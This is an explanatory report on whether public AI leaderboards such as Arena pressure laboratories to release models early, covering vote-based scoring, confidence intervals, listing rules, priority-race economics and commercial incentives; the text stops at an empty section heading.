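# Public AI leaderboards as a pressure to release models quickly

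## How a public leaderboard ranks AI models

A public AI leaderboard is a ranked list of AI models that anyone can read. Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes and others by scores on fixed tests. Laboratories cite their rankings when they launch a model, which raises the question of whether leaderboards push them to release models sooner.

How much a leaderboard pushes laboratories to release models quickly depends partly on its rules. If a laboratory can take first place with a model that nobody outside the company can use, the ranking gives it little reason to hurry a release, but some operators may require a model to be released before it can be ranked first.

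The best-known leaderboard is Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. It began as Chatbot Arena, a project of LMSYS, a research group started by students and faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, with colleagues at other universities. The encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)* dates the launch to 24 April 2023. Nine days later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the first ranking, which covered nine models and used about 4,700 votes. The site moved to its own domain in September 2024 under the name LMArena, and the project became a company in the spring of 2025. It took the name Arena early in 2026. Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained*, a vendor's blog post, dates the change to 28 January. That fits the site's update log, where the team still used "lmarena.ai" on 21 January and had moved to arena.ai by 10 March.

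By 22 November 2026 the text list of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Four of the original nine models held the last four places, in the same order as in May 2023.

### One vote, from prompt to score

Arena sends a user's prompt to two models and shows both answers without the models' names. The user can send both models follow-up prompts before voting for the better one. The names appear only after the vote, and the site draws new models for the next round, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Votes cast after the names appear do not count. Votes from the separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves do not count either, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

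Users cannot choose which two models they get. At least one model in every battle is open to the public, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. Public models normally have equal chances of appearing, though Arena reserves the right to adjust those chances. In April 2025 Arena showed new and leading models more often, partly because users wanted to try them and partly because new models need votes quickly.

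Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats. It turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these battles bring longer and harder prompts, but that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

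LMArena filters out some votes before computing its ranking. In July 2025 the team described two of its filters in the *Leaderboard Changelog*. The first reduces the number of votes on prompts that many users repeat, and drops around 10% of all votes. The second removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 the team added a third filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

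The site has changed how it scores the votes it keeps. At first it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two scores after every game. In an old copy of the ranking code on Hugging Face, each model starts at 1000 points, and a single vote can shift a score by at most 4. If two models have equal scores, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. If one leads by 100 points, it gains only 1.4 for a win and drops 2.6 for a loss, because its higher score made it the likely winner. The operator chooses the size of these steps, and Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) warns that rankings can depend on such choices. Elo scores also depend on the order in which votes arrive, which makes sense for a chess player who improves but much less sense for a model that stays the same.

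In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. It announced the change in a second post titled *Chatbot Arena* (2023) and reported more stable ratings and more precise confidence intervals.

### From votes to a win rate

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor one number, its strength θ. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

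P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

The computer uses logistic regression to find the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. A vote between models A and B also slightly changes the estimate for model C if voters have compared C with either of them, so an old model's score can change without any new votes on it. For a model with 10,000 votes against roughly equal opponents, an extra win adds only about 0.03 points.

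To make the strengths look like chess ratings, Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1000, a step that it calls "purely cosmetic". On the chess scale, a score gap of d points turns into a win rate like this:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of d = 100 points, −d/400 is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The leader's expected share of the votes against the other model is then 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 10 points gives 51.4%.

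The statistical model also predicts results for pairs of AI models that voters have never compared. If A wins 64% of the time against B, and B wins 64% of the time against C, each win rate corresponds to odds of 1.78 to 1. Multiplying these gives A predicted odds of 3.16 to 1 against C, or a 76% chance of winning. Real votes may not follow this pattern, but the fit still produces one score for each AI model.

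Arena appears to still use this scale. The factor of 400 does not determine the scale by itself, because the base of the exponent also matters. With base e instead of base 10, a 100-point lead would mean a win rate of only 56%. The old code uses base 10 and a factor of 400, and the team's changelog, which goes back to July 2025, records no change of scale. The figures below show that the published confidence intervals are also too narrow for base e, which would make them more than twice as wide.

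Users can vote for a tie. Scale AI's *Methodology* for its own rankings, which use the same statistical method but hired evaluators instead of the public, counts a tie as 0.5, or half a win for each side. Arena also publishes a text list that excludes tied votes, and the top models score about 20 points higher on it, as one would expect if ties pull all the models closer together. A 64% win rate on the main list is therefore best read as the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties.

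The second refinement, which Arena calls style control, adds terms to the regression for features of an answer such as length and formatting, so that a model gains less from writing long, heavily formatted replies. The gap between two scores then gives the expected win rate if both models answered in the same style. The raw share of votes can differ from this rate when their styles differ.

Giving each model a single score can also hide differences between groups of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. Sixty per cent of voters rank them from a down to f, and the other forty per cent rank them in reverse. Model a wins 60% of its votes against every rival and comes first, while model f comes last despite being the favourite of 40% of voters. The paper compares this with a second population whose preferences are different but produce the same result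 in every pairing. In the second population, every voter's favourite is a, b or c, so a user who tries the top three will find their favourite. In the first, 40% of users would not. Bradley-Terry returns the same ranking for both populations because it uses only how often each model beats each of the others.

### Confidence intervals, ranks and ties

A score is an estimate from a sample of votes. Next to it, Arena prints a confidence interval, the range within which the true value probably lies. Arena-Rank, the company's open-source ranking package, computes 95% intervals in its example.

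The width of a 95% interval depends on the number of votes. If a model has n votes against opponents of about its own strength, each vote is close to a coin toss, and the standard error of its strength is 2/√n. One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10 points on the chess scale, or about 174. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the margin is roughly 680/√n points.

That is a rough calculation. It comes close to the margins that Arena published for its text list on 18 November 2026:

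| Votes for the model | Calculated margin (points) | Published margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 819 | ±23.8 | ±21 |
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 45,469 | ±3.2 | ±4 |
| 124,742 | ±1.9 | ±2 |

If the scale used base e, the calculated margin at 4,273 votes would be ±24. The leaderboard therefore still uses the chess scale, and the 64% in the example is correct.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. A new model goes from ±20 to ±10 within a few thousand votes, but getting from ±4 to ±2 takes many tens of thousands. For models with many votes, the published margins tend to be a little wider than calculated. LMArena explained in July 2025 that it weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they occur, which keeps heavily sampled models from dominating the fit but adds variance.

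Arena sorts models by score and gives each a "raw rank", with no ties. Next to it, Arena shows a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given all the models' score intervals. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of this model's interval.

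Suppose model P scores 1500±10, Q scores 1492±6 and R scores 1480±5. P's interval (1490 to 1510) overlaps Q's (1486 to 1498), so Arena treats the two as tied and gives each a rank spread of 1 to 2. R's interval (1475 to 1485) lies below both, so its spread is 3 to 3. The raw rank still puts P first and Q second, and a laboratory that wants to announce first place can quote the raw rank and omit the spread.

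### What a model needs in order to hold a rank

In the wording that stood on 27 October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the list to "first-party foundation models that are generally available to the global public". There are four ways to meet the condition:

- The laboratory publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it.
- The laboratory sells access through a programming interface that is public, global and generally accessible, with open pricing and documentation.
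- The laboratory offers the model in a public service such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app.
- The laboratory releases the model early on Arena itself, where anyone can chat with it, and promises a full release.

Only the fourth way lets a laboratory hold a rank before it has released the model elsewhere. To use it, the laboratory must publicly announce that the model will be available in one of the other three ways no later than two weeks after Arena publishes the score. It must also confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model accessible for at least 30 days. Arena marks the score as preliminary in the meantime. If the laboratory misses the deadline, releases a different model, or withdraws access before the 30 days are over, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

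A laboratory can hold first place for at most two weeks without a general release, and the public can use the model during that time. A model available only to selected customers, or only in one country, does not qualify.

An "available" model does not have to be finished, though. The changelog includes many models with "preview" or "experimental" in their names, from Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Amazon among others. On 24 June 2026 Arena replaced qwen3.7-plus-preview with qwen3.7-plus on its list for image understanding. To get a rank, a laboratory needs to open a priced and documented interface for a month, but it does not need to put the model into its main product or promise to keep it for long. If the list creates any pressure, it is pressure to make some version public, which can be a preview.

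Unreleased models can also appear in battles, under code names. Arena collects votes on them, reports the result privately to the laboratory and removes the model, or the laboratory withdraws it earlier. These tests were already common in the spring of 2025, when LMArena counted over 300 of them. They do not produce a public rank by themselves, but once a model is released, Arena can list it immediately using the votes it has already collected. GPT-5, which had been in battles under the name "summit", joined the text list on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged these scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

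Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model and typically waits for more. The model with 819 votes in the table above has fewer than the minimum, perhaps because the filters later removed some of its votes. Arena will not pause or end the test of a model that is already public, even if its laboratory asks, and it publishes the score whatever the result.

Arena may also retire a model from battles when the public can no longer use it, when a newer model in the same series exists, or when several companies offer cheaper models with better scores. A model can still hold a rank for years. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 ranked 307th in November 2026. Arena can also discard some of a model's votes. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its lists using only votes since 1 July, and gave no reason in its entry about the change.

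These rules have grown stricter. LMSYS (2024) published the first version on 1 March 2024. When critics accused the site of favouring large laboratories a year later, its operators replied that they had always published results only for publicly available models. An undated older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, has three ways onto the list and no early-release route. It also admits endpoints run by outside companies if they carry a "third-party" label. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included the early-release route by 30 April 2026, but required only that models be "generally available to the public". The words "global" and "first-party" were added later. Arena had already changed its rules once in April 2025, after Meta tested a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site that differed from the one it released to the public. Requiring an identical model also makes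 statistical sense, because the Bradley-Terry fit treats each model as one fixed competitor. If a laboratory swaps the model at launch, the old score describes a model that the public cannot use.

Arena now runs many lists besides the one for text, including lists for web development, search, images and video. In June 2026 it added one for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with tools. The agent list uses signals such as how often users download the resulting files or show disapproval, so it doesn't rank models by votes alone. Each new list gives laboratories another first place to compete for.

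### Rankings by test scores

Composite indexes rank models by test scores instead of votes. The best known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a set of tests on each model and averages the results into one figure. The company chooses the tests and how much each one counts, and these weights can decide which model leads. Suppose model X scores 80 on a coding test and 40 on a science test, while model Y scores 60 and 64. With equal weights, Y leads by 62 to 60. If coding counts for 60% of the total, X leads by 64 to 61.6. When an operator changes the tests or weights, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. The operator needs only access to the model and enough computing time to run the tests, so a score can be ready on launch day, without weeks of voting on the model under a code name.

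The third kind of ranking is the single headline benchmark, a test whose score laboratories and the press quote when a model comes out. Most of these tests have questions with one right answer, which makes them easy to mark and hard to dispute. As Michigan Engineering notes, they do not capture how well a model writes or creates when there is no single right answer, and vote-based lists exist partly to fill that gap. The makers of a benchmark may also accept results from unreleased models. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, published a record score for OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI did not release o3 to the public until 16 April 2025. OpenAI therefore had credit for the score for almost four months before the release, while Arena's present rules would allow no more than two weeks.

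## The case that leaderboards push laboratories to release early

If the rewards of a ranking go mostly to the leader, and the leader changes every few weeks, a finished model loses value each week it remains unreleased.

Several writers hold parts of this view. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) says that developers of open models may face "growing pressure to release quickly in order to secure visibility and recognition". Tunguz (2026), an investor, describes the turnover of leading AI models as a nearly monthly chant of "the king is dead, long live the king". SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes a repeating cycle in which laboratories raise their scores on a benchmark until they reach the ceiling, and everyone then stops caring about it.

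None of these writers makes the whole argument about the largest laboratories. Liu and colleagues study people who adapt other companies' models, and Tunguz is mainly interested in what the turnover does for customers. The strongest version of the full argument, assembled from parts like these, has five steps.

### The argument step by step

1. **A public ranking makes a small gap visible.** In October 2025, the text list of LMArena had Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 points, Claude Opus 4.1 at 1446, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1445 and GPT-4.5 at 1441. Few users would notice a ten-point lead, or a 51% win rate, in their own chats. LMArena gave all four models rank 1 at the time. With the raw ranks that Arena prints today, they would stand first to fourth, and only Google could announce first place.

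2. **Attention goes mostly to first place.** Tunguz writes that startups build on whichever model wins this month and switch the next. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users, so a large audience sees who leads. The rest of the argument depends on this reward being large.

3. **Only a listed model can hold first place.** Under Arena's release rules, a better model that stays inside the company has no rank. Some makers of fixed tests are less strict, as the early o3 result on ARC-AGI showed.

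4. **Rivals are close behind.** Arena's *March 2026* (2026) lists three newcomers to the text top ten in a single month, from three different companies: Gemini 3.1 Pro in third place, GPT-5.4 High in sixth and Grok-4.20 in seventh. SemiAnalysis gives a reason for such closeness. When one laboratory jumps ahead, the others identify the advance, reverse-engineer it and build it into their own models.

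5. **Each week of waiting therefore risks first place.** If a rival releases a better model during that week, the laboratory that waited may never have its turn at the top. It could spend the week on more training, which might raise the score, or on more safety testing, which usually would not.

Expecting rivals to release early is enough to put pressure on a laboratory, even if nobody there cares about rankings for their own sake. Two laboratories might both prefer two more months of testing, but each still has a reason to release early if it cannot count on the other to wait.

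### The theory of priority races

Economists have studied contests like this in science, where credit goes mostly to whoever publishes first. Long before that, Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025) quote him in *Race to the Bottom* and work out when scientists should be expected to rush.

In their model, two scientists work on the same project, and neither can see how far the other has got. Each first decides how much to invest in getting started, and a larger investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who has started then chooses m, the time to spend on the work before publishing. The quality of the result, Q(m), rises with m, but each extra month adds less than the one before. The project also has a potential P, which is what a perfect result would be worth. The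 first to publish receives a share θ₁ of the project's value and the second receives a smaller share θ₂. If π is the probability of finishing first, and r is the rate at which rewards lose value when they come later, each scientist picks the m that maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π θ₁ + (1 − π) θ₂]

Spending more time on a project improves its quality but lowers the chance of finishing first. Hill and Stein prove that scientists publish sooner when first place is rewarded far more than second, when competitors start close together, and when a competitor is likely to be in the race. The argument about leaderboards assumes that the same conditions hold in AI: only first place draws much attention, several laboratories finish comparable models within weeks of each other, and nobody doubts that the others are competing.

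The potential P multiplies the whole expression, so by itself it does not change the best choice of m. It affects that choice through entry, because both scientists invest more in starting a promising project. Each is then more likely to face a rival, and so publishes sooner. The most promising projects therefore come out fastest and with the lowest quality. The corresponding prediction for AI is that laboratories hurry most with the models they expect to be best.

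The model of scientists racing to publish fits AI imperfectly in two ways. A scientist in the model publishes once, whereas a laboratory can replace a hurried AI model a few weeks later. More seriously, the first scientist to publish a protein structure gets the credit even if the structure is poor, but an AI model takes first place on a leaderboard by its score, whatever its release date. A laboratory that releases too early may therefore not reach first place. If leaderboards do cause haste, the damage should appear mostly in qualities that the ranking does not measure, such as safety or reliability over long use.

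### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein tested their predictions with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its records include dates and standard quality scores. The archive calculates or checks the scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive, and combined three quality scores into one index.

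They also needed to know how promising each project looked before anyone began it. They predicted a structure's citations over three years from facts that a scientist would already have had, such as the type of protein, the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this prediction with structures at the 10th:

| | High-potential compared with low-potential structures |
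|---|---|
| Chance that several teams were racing | 3.8 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About two and a half months shorter, from a base of about 1.8 years |
| Quality index | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein tried several ways of ruling out the possibility that important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the quality gap remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

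Hill and Stein's best comparison uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams publish only 19% of their structures in journals, against 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. If important proteins were simply harder, both groups should do worse on them. By this comparison, competition made the other scientists finish high-potential structures more than four months faster, and at a quality 0.4 standard deviations lower. The structural-genomics teams also did somewhat worse on important proteins, either because they feel some competition too or because those proteins really are harder. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate.

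They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. This supports the claim that competition itself causes the haste and suggests that the effect is not limited to protein research.

Scientists overestimate the penalty for coming second. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, projects that come second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. Scientists had expected 59% fewer, according to a passage from the same article that iSchools, an association of university information schools, quotes on its site. If people at AI laboratories similarly overestimate the value of ranking first, a leaderboard could push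 them to release models sooner even when the actual benefit is modest.

Other teams eventually recover most of the lost quality by depositing better structures of the same protein, but the experiment is then done twice. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repetition has wasted between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. A laboratory can also fix a rushed AI model in its next release, but that does not undo any harm the first version caused.

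All of this evidence concerns credit in science. It makes the mechanism believable and roughly indicates the size of the effect when careers depend on being first. It doesn't measure how strongly a leaderboard affects a company with customers, investors and a safety team.

### How long a model stays first

The argument is stronger the faster the top position changes hands, and it has not always changed hands quickly. When Claude 3 passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in March 2024, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that GPT-4 was over a year old and that it had taken anyone else that year to catch up (Willison 2024, *27th March 2024*).

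More recent leads are much shorter. Smith (2026) summarises LMArena's analysis of every leading model since mid-2023, in which the average leader now keeps first place for about 35 days. Most former leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. OpenAI's o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th. This is a second-hand account on a minor news site. Smith does not give the number of leaders or explain how LMArena counted models that shared first place, so the 35-day figure is rough.

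Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a better-documented count for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leaders up to June 2026, and their median stay was about seven weeks. The longest leads after GPT-4's were these:

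| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The dates give a mean lead of 49 days. This covers the 16 of 17 leads that had ended by 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro took over, which together span 784 days. Tunguz gives 41 days, citing an earlier article of his own. The three figures come from different lists and methods, but all fall between five and seven weeks.

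Epoch counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. It also calculates the scores in retrospect, so the laboratories did not necessarily know at the time who was leading on this index. The count is therefore a better measure of how fast models improved than of any visible reward for leading.

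A model can also lose the lead to a newer one from the same laboratory. In the table, o1 replaced o1-mini, GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5. OpenAI made all of these models, so three of the five longest leads after GPT-4's ended this way. From June to October 2025, OpenAI held the top for 119 days with two models in a row, so a laboratory can lead for much longer than a single model does. Someone who blames leaderboards could answer that OpenAI replaced its own models quickly to stay ahead, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether it did.

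Most releases never reach the top of a leaderboard. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 38 days between flagship releases across the major laboratories in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 so far in 2026. The source is a personal newsletter, and the result depends on which models count as flagships. If its figure for 2026 is right and a lead still lasts about seven weeks, only about one flagship in six takes first place. The other five must have been released for another reason, or because their makers hoped for a better score than they got.

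### What a delay costs: an illustration

In this invented example, a laboratory has finished a model that would take first place today. Rivals overtake the leader at a constant rate, so a leader stays on top for T weeks on average. The laboratory considers waiting d weeks to release it.

The probability that no rival passes the model's score during those weeks is e^(−d/T). If a rival does pass it, the laboratory misses first place and gets nothing. If none does, the model takes first place d weeks late. Because the rate is constant, it can then still expect T weeks at the top. The laboratory therefore keeps this share of the value:

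share kept = e^(−d/T)

If T is 5 weeks, close to the figure reported for LMArena, a laboratory that works on a model for four more weeks before release keeps e^(−0.8), or 45%, of the prize. In a slower race, where T is 20 weeks, it keeps e^(−0.2), or 82%.

The delay can still be worthwhile if the extra work makes the model better, so that it stays first for longer. If the new mean stay is T′, waiting is worthwhile when T′ × e^(−d/T) > T, or T′ > T × e^(d/T). For T = 5 weeks and d = 4 weeks, T′ must exceed 5 × 2.23, or about 11 weeks, so four weeks of work would have to more than double the model's mean time at the top.

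| Mean stay at the top | Value kept after a one-week delay | Value kept after a four-week delay | Mean stay needed for four weeks to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks (LMArena, as reported by Smith) | 82% | 45% | 11.1 weeks |
| 41 days (Tunguz) | 84% | 51% | 11.6 weeks |
| 7 weeks (from Epoch AI's dates) | 87% | 56% | 12.4 weeks |
| 20 weeks (invented, for comparison) | 95% | 82% | 24.4 weeks |

The needed improvement is 123% in the first row and 22% in the last. One week of extra work must lengthen the expected stay by 22% if T is 5 weeks, and by 5% if T is 20. Few late improvements to a finished model are likely to lengthen the stay by 22% for each week of work, so the argument is persuasive if its assumptions hold.

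Several of those assumptions make waiting look worse than it is. The example gives second place no value, although Hill and Stein allow the runner-up some of the credit. If a laboratory that misses first place still gets half of the value, a four-week delay at T = 5 keeps 72% of the value instead of 45%. The example also leaves out the chance that the improved model beats a rival released during the delay. Extra work can win back first place as well as prolong it, so the true threshold is lower than 11 weeks. A hurried release can also fail in public, and the formula does not include the resulting harm.

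The constant rate does not fit Epoch's count very well either. If rivals overtook at a constant rate, half of all leads would end within 69% of the mean stay, or about 34 days for a mean of 49. Epoch reports a median of about seven weeks, roughly the same as the mean. Leads are more even in length than a constant rate would produce, so the risk of being overtaken is probably low just after a change of leader and higher some weeks later. How much a laboratory loses by waiting a week then depends on how recently its rivals released their last models.

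T also depends on what the laboratories do. Leads are short partly because everyone releases often, and if all laboratories waited an extra month, each would lose much less by waiting. A single laboratory cannot bring that about and has to take the present T as given, so the race can go on even if every participant would prefer a slower one.

The formula does not depend on why the top position is valuable. It would apply equally if there were no leaderboard and the prize were a large contract for the best model of the month. When leads are short, a laboratory loses more by delaying, whatever the prize is, so the claim that rankings cause the haste needs separate evidence.

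### A study of open models on Hugging Face

Liu and colleagues applied Hill and Stein's framework to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Anyone can download an open model there, adapt it and publish the result as a derivative model. A popular original, or base model, can attract hundreds of derivatives, and users can "like" the ones they value.

On 3 February 2026, the researchers collected data on about 2.56 million public models. They selected the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 and kept derivatives released within a year of their base model. After removing derivatives with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads, they had 66,935 derivatives of 805 base models.

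They then regressed the logarithm of a derivative's likes on the number of days between the base model's release and the derivative's, the number of other derivatives of the same base model released in the same week, the derivative's downloads, and the base model's downloads. They controlled for the month of the base model's release.

| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Days since the base model's release | −0.0011 |
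| Derivatives in the same week (logarithm) | −0.0665 |
| Downloads of the base model (logarithm) | 0.0597 |
| Downloads of the derivative (logarithm) | 0.2988 |

All four are statistically significant at the 1% level, and together with the control they explain about 35% of the variation in likes. If the logarithms are natural, a derivative released 100 days later has about 10% fewer likes, and doubling the number of competitors in the same week is associated with about 4.5% fewer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis for each month of base models, the coefficient on lateness was negative in 11 of 12 months and the coefficient on same-week competition was negative in 10. They conclude that the community rewards early entry.

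The study's main finding may come from how it counted likes. Hugging Face gives only the total up to the day the data was collected, so a derivative released 100 days later had 100 fewer days to gain likes. Among derivatives whose base models came out in the same month, the delay and the lost time are almost equal, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Controlling for downloads helps only partly because, although downloads also build up over time, they partly result from the visibility the study is trying to measure.

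Likes are also a poor measure of quality, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Hill and Stein used scores that the archive had checked and found that hurried work was worse. Liu and colleagues found that late work was less popular, which at most shows a reward for speed. It does not show that developers hurried to get the reward or that hurried models were worse.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence about the largest laboratories. An individual can adapt an open model in days at low cost and lose nothing if nobody notices it, while a frontier laboratory spends months and a great deal of money on a model, sells it under contract and has to answer for what it does. Likes on Hugging Face are also not a leaderboard score. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether a model took first place on any list or when its developer had planned to release it.

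## The case that customers and capital set release dates

A laboratory that holds back a finished model loses sales, whether or not anyone ranks the model. On this view, laboratories would release models about as quickly without public leaderboards.

Anthropic comes close to this view in its IPO prospectus, telling investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025. He told staff that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force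 the company to*. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the code red as a way to focus the company, and spoke about improving the models faster and selling more to businesses.

Neither Hsu nor Lightcap was discussing leaderboards, and Anthropic's statement does not rule out that rankings matter too. Anyone who argues that leaderboards are not a cause of quick releases also has to explain why releases and rankings move together.

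### One cause, two effects

Suppose there are four laboratories where nobody has ever looked at a leaderboard. Each finishes a better model every ten weeks, tests it for two weeks and releases it. Their schedules are evenly spaced and each new model beats all earlier ones, so a new model takes first place every two and a half weeks.

Finishing a model here causes both its release and its rise in the ranking, which is why the two coincide. The lead changes every two and a half weeks, and each release comes two and a half weeks after a rival took first place. An outside observer might mistakenly conclude that each laboratory was hurrying to win the lead back.

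Arena normally gives a model a public rank only once people can use it, so releases and new rankings almost automatically coincide. Short leads and frequent releases are therefore likely whether leaderboards or competition for customers and capital set release dates. Better evidence of leaderboard pressure would be a laboratory cutting its testing from two weeks to one after a rival took first place, though even then it might have been trying to keep its customers.

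### What a laboratory would lose by waiting

According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic says that each new version of Claude has increased its sales and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. This shows how quickly customers move to new models, but Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue by releasing nothing for six months, because many customers would have kept paying for the older models.

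The table gives the latest figures for the two companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | No figure here | Close to $50 billion (finance chief, in an interview) |
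| Annualised revenue, end of November | No figure here | About $50 billion (unnamed sources) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion (company filing) | Around $750 billion by 2030 (press report) |

Anthropic's figures come from an amended version of its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it first filed on 26 October. Financial Express gives the quarterly results, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* also gives the commitments. OpenAI does not publish accounts. Its quarterly revenue comes from a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its operating loss from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its other figures come from a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The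 two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so the comparison is rough.

The figures from unnamed sources need some caution. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that people familiar with OpenAI's finances put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said the company had ended that month with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. Mills's sources may have counted something different or been wrong.

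Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came to about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raised sales by a tenth (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost the company about $130 million in revenue, and four weeks would cost about $520 million. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing during the delay. TechCentral.ie reports that the company has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever the state of its business.

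Some customers would leave faster than others. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, and people who pay by the month can easily stop. Developers can switch even faster. On Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many different models, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half of it in August. Large companies probably move more slowly because they build a model into their own systems, but losing their contracts is more serious because the rival that wins them may keep them for years. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September.

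A weak model also reduces sales. The Wall Street Journal's sources say that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. At the end of November, annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook for the quarter. If customers reward good models and ignore weak ones, a laboratory has a commercial reason to release early, but also to wait until the model is good.

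Investors also give companies a reason to release models quickly. In late October, some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after the company shared some financial details at an investor event. TechCentral.ie attributes the decline to growth slowing from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links the slowdown partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If both are right, a few months of disappointing models contributed to a loss of about $500 billion in estimated value.

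A company about to sell shares would like to have a strong new model on the market. Claude Fable 5.2 was newly released in the week of 9 to 15 November, and PYMNTS expected Anthropic's first public sale of shares the following week. The sale raised $81 billion. The timing fits the idea that capital sets release dates, but it is weak evidence because laboratories released models so often in 2026 that almost any date would have been close to a release.

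### Releases that could not take first place

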